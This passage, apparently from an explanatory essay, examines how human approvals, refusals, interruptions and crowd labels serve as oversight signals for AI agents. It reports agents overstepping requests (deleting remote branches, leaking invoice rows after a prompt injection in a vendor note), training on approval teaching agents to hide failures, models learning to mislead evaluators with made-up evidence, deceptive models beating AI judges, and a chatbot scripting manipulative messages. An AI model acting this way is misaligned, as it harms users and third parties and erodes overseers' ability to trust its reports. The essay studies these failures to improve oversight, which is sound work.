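The approval lowers the estimated probability that the action is dangerous from 1% to about 0.9%. A refusal changes the estimate more, but it is far from proof of danger. Out of 10,000 proposed actions, users would refuse about 14 of the 100 dangerous ones and 297 of the 9,900 safe ones, so only 4.4% of refused actions would be dangerous. After 50 prompts, when people refuse only 5% of dangerous commands, a refusal would raise the estimate to only about 1.7%.

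Users approve 97% of requests, so a model trained on these answers would probably learn mostly that people approve things.

Users' answers can be more informative when approval prompts are clearer and less frequent. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only", but instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. When the agent asks to send that file, the recipient is approved and the filename looks ordinary, so a short prompt gives the reviewer no reason to object. The fullest version of the prompt quotes the user's restriction and shows that the file was built from raw invoice rows.

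In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve or refuse every action, each described in plain language.

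The last two columns of the table show the same calculation for each set of results, again assuming that one action in 100 is bad.

| People and prompt | Bad actions approved | Good actions approved | Chance an approved action is bad | Chance a refused action is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 86.4% | 97% (from real users) | 0.9% | 4.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
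| Hossain and colleagues, restriction and consequence shown | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.3% | 5.1% |
| Yan, plain description of every action | 40.3% | 94.1% | 0.4% | 9.3% |

With the fuller prompt, an approval was about twice as strong as evidence that a request was safe, but a refusal was no stronger as evidence that it was unsafe, because people also refused more of the safe requests. Their median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds. Hossain and colleagues also compared this prompt with a log that listed the same facts in chronological order. People approved 24.2% of unsafe requests with the prompt and 32.5% with the log, but the study was too small to rule out chance. Most of the improvement over the short description came from giving people more facts.

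Both laboratory results are probably better than a developer would get in practice. The sessions were short, and 39% of the requests were bad in one study and half in the other. Someone who finds a problem every few minutes has more reason to keep looking than someone who finds one a week.

Compensating for missed dangers by adding reviewers would take many people and block many safe actions. If $n$ people review each action independently, any one of them can block it, and each misses 86.4% of dangerous actions, together they would catch a fraction $1 - 0.864^n$ of the dangerous ones. Fifteen reviewers would catch 88.8%, so matching the classifier's 89% would take 16. If each also refused 3% of safe actions, the group would block $1 - 0.97^{16}$, or 39%, of safe actions. An earlier version of the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, almost all of which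 were presumably harmless.

Real reviewers would do worse than this because people tend to overlook the same things. Requiring a majority to block an action would stop almost nothing, since most people approve. Statistical pooling can make better use of the answers than a simple veto, but it can't extract much information from people who respond almost the same way to safe and dangerous actions.

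### Where users do push back

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual requests. A yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit of information, and only if users reject half the time. At a 39% rejection rate the limit is about 0.97 bits, and at 3% it is about 0.19, so an answer about a plan can give a developer up to five times as much information as an answer about an individual request.

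Users may reject a safe plan because it is a poor way to do what they wanted, which they are well placed to judge. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey stepped in for similar reasons. About 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked. Only 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

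Experienced users seem to move from approving each step to watching the work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

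Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring and argues against rules that would require people to approve every action. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. And when an agent doesn't stop for approval, interrupting it is the main way to object, so some of the added interruptions may be for actions that users would otherwise have refused to approve.

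Interruptions could still be useful labels, because the user has to notice something and make the effort to act. But developers can't count every one as a complaint. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, the largest group, 32%, were cases where the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% of cases the user already had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their requirements. The user's next message often shows which of these happened, so developers should store it with the interruption. Developers can learn very little from a turn without an interruption, since the user may have been away from the screen.

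### Asking about intentions

These results suggest that people are poor at spotting a dangerous command in a stream of prompts but much more willing to correct an agent that has misunderstood them. Anthropic's classifier has nearly the opposite weakness. In Anthropic's test of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what employees wanted, an early version missed 17%. In most of the misses that staff examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't specified whether it may overwrite the shared history of the code. Sometimes the classifier had treated approval of a similar earlier action as consent.

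It is better to ask users what they meant, because only they know. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a user told an agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the local ones. If the prompt just shows the command, the user has to work out what it does. They can answer "Did you mean the branches on the server too?" without interpreting the command, and their answer is a usable label even if the classifier would have blocked the command anyway.

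Developers can also use refusals to test a classifier, as Anthropic did with the 52 cases. These came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the labels were partly a by-product of everyday use. Even a company with many heavy users of its own agent had few such cases. A test built this way also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

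### Fewer prompts, about less routine things

Asking users about larger decisions means fewer prompts, and users seem to give those decisions more thought. A user can approve a plan once, and the system can ask again only when the agent departs from it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59% of developers who had intervened because an agent changed more than requested wanted it to check in before leaving the original plan, compared with 34% of the others. The system still needs to compare each action with the plan and with the agent's earlier actions, because a series of permitted steps can end in a forbidden result, as in the invoice example.

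Asking people to decide on whole categories of action in advance worked less well. Another group in Yan's study set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, but chose "ask" 81% of the time, which put off most of the decisions. When prompted, they approved 67% of the actions nobody had requested, compared with 40% in the group that had to decide on everything. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected. The groups were small, though, and Yan assigned some later recruits directly to the rule-setting group.

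Standing permissions can also become too broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Nearly all of these users had at least one rule so broad that it allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. These sessions produce no approvals or refusals, and they carry risks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found automatic approval in 80 of them. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without explaining its effect on the files.

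Prompts should therefore be rare enough that people leave them on, and reserved for unusual actions. Salerno and colleagues found that 77% of practitioners looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they hadn't expected. A prompt can use this by pointing out what is unusual about the action, such as a file outside the project or a recipient the user never mentioned.

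Turan (2026) used a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* to show why asking users to approve every action can make a system less safe. The simulated reviewer was perfectly reliable for the first $C$ prompts, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further prompt, down to a minimum of 20%. With $C = 25$, referring all 125 actions to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy referred 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, because the reviewer was more reliable when the important actions arrived.

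The result follows from the assumed fatigue, as Turan says, so a designer can't use it to work out how many prompts are too many. Anthropic's testers were also far from perfect at the start of a session. A designer would have to measure how attention declines among real users of the product, and the decline might begin well before the end of the day's first session.

The system should record why a user refuses an action. Salerno and colleagues distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting the whole approach, and some of the people they interviewed refused deletions because they preferred to do the deleting themselves. These people agreed with the deletions and objected only to the agent doing them. Users could give their reason with one optional click: "not this step", "not this approach" or "I'll do it myself". Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable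 preference, since users may approve out of fatigue.

### Planting requests that users should refuse

Developers could add control items to a permission system by planting requests that users should refuse. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a single control item shown to 1,053 people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends routinely planting artificial failures, known bad outputs or replays of near misses among the requests reviewers see. For cases taken from past activity, it suggests giving people plenty of time to work out the right answer, then comparing that answer with what reviewers catch under a normal workload.

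The measurements could reveal a failing system before an accident happens. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes tracking over time the share of planted faults that reviewers catch, and argues that someone who never overrules a machine known to make errors isn't really reviewing it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes that companies disclose the share of planted faults that get past both AI monitors and people. In Anthropic's experiment, that share would have been 110 of 1,053, or 10.4%.

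There are good objections to planting test requests in a product people use for their own work. The tests take up users' time and attention, which are already scarce. If one request in 100 is dangerous and the developer plants another one in 100, about half of the requests that look dangerous will be tests. A user who discovers this might approve a truly dangerous request, assuming it is a test. Anthropic's testers also knew they were taking part in an evaluation, unlike someone who has just opened a coding tool.

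Developers can reduce some of these drawbacks by planting test requests rarely, revealing each one as soon as the user answers, and then showing the real request. Each test must be a request that the user would be right to refuse even if it were real. The planted command must never run. Developers must also keep the user's answer out of the agent's training data, because training on it would penalize the agent for something it didn't propose.

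Making planted items realistic is harder. An obviously destructive command that is unrelated to the task mainly tests whether the user looked at the prompt. Someone could catch it every time and still approve the file of invoice rows. Subtle items would test more, but people may disagree about the right answer. Turan had three AI personas with different attitudes to risk sort the same 125 actions, and they agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.52). Planted items are therefore most reliable for obvious dangers, and users probably catch a smaller share of subtle dangers than of planted items.

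A user can also pass every test by refusing everything, so the system has to track refusals of safe actions too. Few users will see enough planted items to get a fair individual score. One item each was enough to estimate the average for Anthropic's 1,053 testers to within about two percentage points. But for a single user who catches half of 20 planted items, the margin of error is about 22 points, and collecting those 20 answers would take 2,000 prompts at one item per 100 prompts.

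If a user fails a planted item, the developer can hardly lock them out of their own work, but the system could send more of their requests to a classifier, show them fewer and clearer prompts, or give their approvals less weight as labels. Individual scores are not very informative, so it would be safer to make most of these changes for everyone, based on the average catch rate at each point in a session.

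## Checking and combining labels when the right answer is unknown

Developers usually start with control items, which are questions they have already answered. These catch careless labellers, since someone who answers yes-or-no questions at random has a 3% chance of getting five right in a row. To judge labels on all other questions, developers mostly compare them with other labels. Several people label each item, so that one person's mistake doesn't decide the result. When developers combine these labels, they give more weight to the people who seem most reliable. Finally, experts check a sample of the results, because comparing labels can't reveal a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

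### The ESP Game

The ESP Game, described in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004), collected labels for pictures without any known answers by relying on agreement between strangers. The game paired players at random and showed both the same image. Each player typed guesses without seeing the other's, and they scored as soon as both had typed the same word. A pair had two and a half minutes to get through 15 images, with bonus points for finishing the set, and could skip an image only if both asked to. Players were told only to "think like each other", not to describe the picture. Because the image was all they had in common, the easiest way to match was to name something in it.

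The word they agreed on became a label for the image and was off-limits to later pairs who saw the same image. The game showed up to six of these off-limits words and retired an image once pairs kept passing on it. Designers could require several pairs to agree before accepting a label, but in the version that von Ahn and Dabbish tested, one pair was enough.

In four months of 2003, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images, and 33 of them played for more than 50 hours each. A pair produced 3.89 labels a minute. At that rate, 5,000 people playing around the clock could have given one label to each of the 425 million images in Google's index in 31 days. The labels were accurate. Fifteen people who had never played looked at six labels for each of 20 images. On average, they said they would use 5.1 of the six to describe the image and that 0.1 had nothing to do with it.

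Google licensed the ESP Game and ran its own version, the Google Image Labeler. By July 2008, at least 200,000 people had played the ESP Game and produced over 50 million labels. EduTechWiki's *ESP game* (2013) reports that the project ended in September 2011.

### Why players typed the obvious word

Accurate labels can still be nearly useless. Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, wrote a program that played Google's version without looking at the image. From earlier labels, it had learned which words tend to go together. Given a set $S$ of off-limits words, it ranked each possible next word $t$ by

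$$P(t)\prod_{s \in S} P(s \mid t)$$

where $P(t)$ is how common the word is as a label, and $P(s \mid t)$ is how often $s$ is already on an image that receives the label $t$. In one game, the off-limits words were "car" and "suv". The program tried "wheels" and "vehicle", then matched its human partner on "truck".

Over 205 games, the program matched its partners on 69% of 1,335 images, and on 81% of those with at least one off-limits word. The off-limits words were meant to push players toward more specific labels, but the program could also use them to infer what was in the picture. Robertson and colleagues found other signs of redundancy in the labels. Of the images labelled "guy", 81% were also labelled "man", and more than 10% of the off-limits words were colours.

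A label that a program can predict from earlier labels adds little to a dataset, and when two players in a labeling game match on one, it doesn't show that either looked closely. Agreement between people who rate AI answers has the same weakness, because two raters who approve of a long, polite answer may have noticed only its length and politeness.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) showed that typing obvious words was a sensible way to play. In its model, each player chooses how hard to think, and then the order in which to type the words that come to mind. Low effort brings to mind only the most common words that fit the image, while high effort draws on all the words that fit. If players only want to match as early as possible, making a low effort and typing the most common words first is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing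 strategy alone. This holds unless all the words are equally common. Low effort is the best choice even when the partner makes a high effort.

The result changes if players prefer to match on rare words. Typing the rarest words first then becomes an equilibrium, and so does high effort if the points rise suitably with rarity and word frequencies follow the pattern typical of English. But players in this version of the model don't care how long a match takes, which is hard to arrange in a game against the clock.

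Google had tried to reward specific words with scores from 50 to 150 points. Robertson and colleagues found that these scores were only weakly related to how rare the words were. Their program chose the same first word in 95% of cases whether it was set to maximize matches or points. They proposed awarding $-\log_2 p$ points for a match, where $p$ is the probability the program gave that word. A word with a probability of 50% would earn one point, and one with a probability of one in a thousand would earn about ten. They also suggested hiding the off-limits words, or making obvious words count only after ten seconds.

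Even a good scoring rule can discourage experts from reporting what other raters may not know. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, describe a player who recognizes a woodcock but types "bird" because the other player may not know the species. They prove that rewarding agreement elicits what people know in common, and that no other scheme can reliably elicit more if it cannot verify answers and assumes nothing about what people know. If developers rewarded raters for agreeing about AI answers, a chemist who spotted a subtle error would lose out by reporting it.

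### Peer prediction and spot checks

Peer prediction is a family of scoring rules that pay people according to how well their answers predict other people's answers. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, compare many of them. One rule pays raters $i$ and $j$ for agreeing on an item, then subtracts the agreement to be expected if they had been looking at different items:

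$$\text{reward} = \mathbb{1}[\text{same answer}] - \sum_s F_i(s)\,F_j(s)$$

The first term is 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. $F_i(s)$ is the share of rater $i$'s other answers that are $s$. Suppose people rate AI answers as "good" or "bad". The table uses invented numbers to show the average reward for three ways of rating.

| What both raters do | Agreement on the same item | Expected on different items | Average reward |
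|---|---|---|---|
| Say "good" every time | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Read carefully and call 90% of answers good | 90% | 82% | 0.08 |
| Say "good" if the answer is long, as half of them are | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The rule makes blanket approval worthless, but judging by length earns raters six times as much as reading. Gao and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If people can easily see some irrelevant feature, such as length or formatting, no rule based only on their reports can guarantee that careful, honest rating earns the most.

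Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme for student peer grading. A teaching assistant regrades a random share of the work, and students earn more on that share the closer their grades are to the assistant's. They get a fixed reward for the rest. Students therefore do best by grading carefully, whatever other students do. Gao and colleagues show that this scheme takes fewer trusted grades than repairing any of the applicable peer-prediction rules they knew of. A chatbot's developer can't use the scheme as it stands, because users aren't paid for their ratings and lose nothing by rating carelessly. But the developer can have experts check a random share of the ratings, and can give less weight to kinds of rating that often turn out to be wrong.

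Peer prediction may be more useful for training AI models, since developers control what a model is rewarded for. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, had several models answer the same question and scored each answer by how much it helped another model predict the rest:

$$\ln P(A_t \mid A_s) - \ln P(A_t)$$

Here $A_s$ is the answer being scored and $A_t$ is another model's answer. If the predicted probability of $A_t$ is 20% without $A_s$ and 60% with it, the score is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then trained it on these scores. The second step restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the predicting model had only 135 million parameters. AI judges, however, did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

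Their guarantees cover a model that deceives alone but not models that collude. Models can also share a false belief without colluding, and an answer based on that belief would predict the other models' answers as well as a true answer would.

### What repeated labels add

The simplest way to combine several labels is to take the most common one. If $n$ people each have a probability $p$ of being right on a yes-or-no question, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

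$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

for an odd number of people. With five people who are each right 70% of the time, exactly three are right with probability 0.309, exactly four with probability 0.360, and all five with probability 0.168. These add up to 0.837, so the majority is right about 84% of the time.

| Accuracy of one person | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
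|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |

The last row shows that voting reduces accuracy when people are wrong more often than right, as they may be about a persuasive falsehood.

Most of the gain also disappears when people make the same mistakes. Suppose a fifth of AI answers contain a confident false claim that fools everyone, and each person judges the other answers correctly 87.5% of the time. Each person is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is right only 79% of the time and a majority of eleven 80%, and adding more people can't raise that further. The vote on the misleading answers is unanimous and wrong, so a developer who treats agreement as a measure of confidence would trust those labels most.

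Statisticians describe this loss with an effective number of independent voters,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between two people's errors. With a correlation of 0.2, eleven people are worth 3.7 independent ones, and no crowd is worth more than five. reCAPTCHA's voting worked well because two strangers rarely misread a word in the same way.

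AI judges can supply extra votes, but their errors are often highly correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.4 independent judges, and that the best single judge outperformed the panel's majority vote. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) tested trading predictions from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if their errors had been independent. The three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters.

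### Estimating who is reliable

Majority voting also wastes information when some people are much better than others. King's lecture *Quality Assurance* gives the example of three people who are right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time. If they err independently, their majority is right only 67% of the time, so a developer would do better to use only the best person's answers. For independent errors on a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely, the best weight for each person's vote is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the person is right. The weights are −0.8, 0.4 and 2.2, so the best person's vote always decides the result. The person who is right 30% of the time gets a negative weight because their answer is evidence for the opposite.

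Developers can estimate these accuracies from control items. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do it without any known answers. Their problem was errors in patients' records. The method works in a loop:

1. Take the majority answer on each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each person's answers with this guess to estimate how often they make each kind of mistake.
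3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability that each possible answer is the true one.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each look at the same 5,000 AI answers and flag those they think are faulty. The first round counts an answer as faulty if at least two of them flagged it, which gives 836 answers. Ana flagged 92% of these, but that overstates the share of faulty answers she catches, because her own votes helped decide which answers counted as faulty. After many rounds, the estimates settle. By these estimates, 20% of the answers are faulty, Ana flags 80% of the faulty answers and 10% of the sound ones, Ben flags 80% of the faulty and 20% of the sound, and Cal flags 20% of the faulty and 5% of the sound.

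| Who flagged the answer | Number of answers | Majority verdict | Estimated chance it is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 132 | Faulty | 97% |
| Ana and Ben | 588 | Faulty | 87% |
| Ana and Cal | 48 | Faulty | 67% |
| Ben and Cal | 68 | Faulty | 47% |
| Only Ana | 432 | Sound | 30% |
| Only Ben | 812 | Sound | 16% |
| Only Cal | 152 | Sound | 5% |
| Nobody | 2,768 | Sound | 1% |

The fourth row comes from multiplying the share of faulty answers by the chance of seeing those three votes on a faulty answer, which gives 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0064. The same calculation for a sound answer gives 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0072. The chance that the answer is faulty is therefore 0.0064 / (0.0064 + 0.0072), or 47%, even though two of the three people flagged it.

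Ben and Cal both judge 80% of the answers correctly. Cal approves nearly everything, which is usually correct because most answers are sound. Ben's approval lowers the odds that an answer is faulty by 75%, while Cal's lowers them by only about 16%. A single accuracy score would hide this difference, which matters for any source of labels in which people approve by habit, as many do with permission prompts.

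The method changes the verdict on only 68 answers here and raises accuracy only from 91.4% to 91.5%. It is more useful for deciding what to check next. The 432 answers that only Ana flagged probably include about 128 faulty ones, so they are good candidates for expert review. Small gains are also common in practice. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) reports that majority voting beat most of the more elaborate models on many real datasets.

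The method also assumes that people's errors are independent of one another, given the true answer. If Ben and Cal both liked long answers, the method would count their agreement as independent confirmation and lower Ana's estimated accuracy when she was right. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) shows that the Dawid–Skene method can recover the truth even when most people answer at random, while majority voting fails in that case. It also shows that majority voting is more robust when the method's assumptions are wrong.

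### When only one person has seen the answer

These methods, including Dawid and Skene's, need several people to label the same item, but usually only one user has seen a given chatbot conversation. If a user complains about half of the answers they get, they may be hard to please or the answers may have been bad, and we can't tell which from their ratings alone.

Developers could show the conversation to other people, but users tell chatbots about their health, work and other people, and removing names may not hide the users' identities. Removing more detail takes away what a reader needs to judge the answer. Even with the full text, a stranger may not know what the user wanted. About half of the complaints that Don-Yehiya and colleagues classified reflected one person's wishes, so another reader's disagreement wouldn't show that such a complaint was mistaken.

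Pooling ratings from similar conversations partly makes up for having only one rating per answer. If thousands of users ask for help with tax forms, their combined ratings can show whether a new version of the model handles the topic better. They don't show which particular answers were wrong, so pooling helps more with comparing versions than with finding harmful cases.

Another option is to ask the same person again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 choices between AI answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, though with so few comparisons the true figure could be about 11 points higher or lower. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one rater scored some of the same AI images again after six months, with moderate consistency (a weighted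 kappa of 0.54). The rater seemed to have become more sensitive to errors in the images, which were not especially ambiguous. Repeating a question can thus reveal unstable labels, but it can't show that a stable label is correct.

The remaining option is to have experts check the labels, if the user gives permission to share the conversation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) suggests that experts can settle questions of correctness better than questions of significance. Scientists assessed individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* journals. When two of them assessed the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 60% of the time on how significant it was.

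Their kappa for correctness was only 0.28, despite the 86% agreement. Kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. It can be very low when nearly all items belong in one category. In *PairPref* (2026), one person accepted all 200 test items and another accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but chance alone would also give 99.5%, so kappa was 0. Such raters aren't necessarily careless. They just haven't shown that they can agree on the exceptions, which in safety work are the cases that matter. An audit should therefore include plenty of suspected failures. It should also include a random sample of answers that nobody complained about, since mistakes that everyone shares would be among them.

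### When disagreement isn't a mistake

Even experts often disagree about which of two AI answers is better. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement was higher on law and regulation (a kappa of 0.50) than on the arts (0.35).

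Agreement can be lower still on social and emotional matters. In *SocialArena* (2026), three raters chose among four possible verdicts on each pair of answers, and all three agreed 39% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, raters of the same conversation agreed on the better answer 57.6% of the time on average. The two raters who differed most in age and background agreed no more often than chance, though with only three raters this may be a coincidence.

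We can't tell from these figures whether people made mistakes or wanted different things. Experts comparing research reports, for example, agreed 71.4% of the time. Suppose one report in each pair really is better, and each expert independently picks it 83% of the time. Two experts would then agree about 71% of the time, and all three would agree on 57% of the pairs. The rates would be the same if nobody made mistakes, everyone preferred the same report in 43% of pairs, and tastes were evenly split on the rest. If the disagreement comes from mistakes, the majority of three experts picks the better report 92% of the time, but if it comes from taste, the majority on more than half of the pairs depends only on which three experts the developer asked.

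Treating differences in taste as noise can leave a minority permanently worse off. Suppose 60% of users want cautious medical advice and 40% want blunt advice. A reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons would score the cautious style higher, and a model trained to maximize that score would be cautious with everyone. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) instead trains AI judges to predict how people's preferences are distributed. A developer who knows that users are split 60 to 40 can have the model ask each user which style they want. Ordinary AI judges are a poor substitute for this information. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that they and reward models match human ratings less well on answers people disagree about.

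When an answer has to serve everyone, developers can look for agreement between people who usually disagree. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, describes the simplest rule, which is to rank each statement by its approval in the group that likes it least. A statement with 65% and 60% approval in two groups would rank above one with 95% and 30%.

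Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, does something similar without asking people which group they belong to. Users write notes to add context to posts, and other users rate the notes. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula that predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

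Here $\mu$ is the general level of ratings, $i_u$ is how generously the user rates, and $i_n$ is how helpful the note is. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the user's and the note's positions on a scale of disagreement that the system infers from past ratings. The product $f_u f_n$ accounts for the support a note gets because it suits one side. A note counts as helpful if $i_n$, the part that remains after removing that support, is at least 0.40.

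Suppose every user is at either +1 or −1 on the scale, and $\mu + i_u$ is 0.2 for all of them. One note gets helpful votes from 90% of the users at +1 and 10% of those at −1. Ignoring the penalties that keep the estimates small, the two equations give $i_n = 0.3$ and $f_n = 0.4$, so X doesn't show the note. A second note gets helpful votes from 70% of each side, which gives $i_n = 0.5$ and $f_n = 0$, so X shows it. If four-fifths of the raters were at +1, the first note would win a simple vote, 74% to 70%.

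*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes training language models in this way. A reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a note, and the reward would be based on the support they share. The paper warns that a model trained only to maximize this reward would soon settle on safe, bland text. Accuracy can also suffer, because people may disagree about a fact along political lines. *Community Notes* (2025) cites a Center for Countering Digital Hate report that found 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation never got enough agreement to appear.

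Notes on X are public, and the same people rate many of them, so the system can estimate each rater's viewpoint. Private chats meet neither condition. A developer could meet both by asking volunteers to rate a shared set of answers to contested questions, but those ratings would no longer be a by-product of everyday use.

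## Work that users cannot judge

Combining labels cancels out careless mistakes, but it can't add knowledge that none of the labellers had. Users' ability to judge what they are labelling limits how useful their by-product labels can be. This hardly affected reCAPTCHA, because almost anyone could read the words, but it is a serious problem for AI agents, which people often use for work they can't do themselves or don't have time for.

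Suppose the owner of a small shop asks an agent to build a website that takes card payments. The site looks good and the first order goes through, so the owner keeps it and the agent's developer records a success. That label could be wrong for four reasons. The owner may lack the skill to judge payment code. A programmer might have the skill but not the time to read several thousand lines. Neither would notice if the agent had copied the customer list to an outside service while it worked. If card numbers leak, the people harmed are the shop's customers, who didn't rate the site.

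Developers can hire experts who have the skill and time to judge the work. But these experts still can't judge behaviour that nobody shows them, and they may not consider the customers.

### What the user doesn't see, and who doesn't get a vote

If people see only part of what a system did, their labels can't capture how good its behaviour was. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this partial observability. Suppose an agent's final test fails in one job out of five. If users approve every job except those with a reported failure, an agent that reports its failures gets 80% approval and one that hides them gets 100%. Training on those labels teaches the agent to hide failures.

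The paper classifies partial observability as tractable, and developers can show users more, such as a log of the agent's actions. The agent's own account is a poor substitute for such a log. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read 29 matched pairs of AI sessions and tried to tell from the text alone whether the AI had followed instructions about how to do its work. They barely agreed (a kappa of 0.13), and the majority did not recognize any of the 15 compliant responses as compliant. The study was small and deliberately difficult, but it shows that people can mistakenly doubt honest work as well as trust dishonest work.

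Harm to other people is harder to fix by showing the user more. Sharma and colleagues used an AI classifier on 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found some in which Claude labeled absent people "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. In others, Claude scripted romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, with instructions on when to send them and tactics for manipulating the recipient. The user might be delighted with this help, but the recipient has no way to give feedback on it.

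### Training on approval: the 2024 experiment and its flaws

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model more correct or only more convincing. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks had known answers, so the researchers could compare what people approved with what was correct.

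The team trained one question-answering model with a reward model built from Arena votes, and another with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the team rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering students judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after training. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

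| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

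Correctness barely changed, so training had made the models more persuasive without making them better at the task. The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds, up from 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's code was harder to read, so they had to rely on those tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. In the reading task, the trained models made up more convincing evidence, including statistics.

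Later work has undermined much of this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, although passages averaged about 5,000. In about 87% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the model couldn't learn to answer correctly. The reward model was given none of the passage and couldn't have detected correct answers. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

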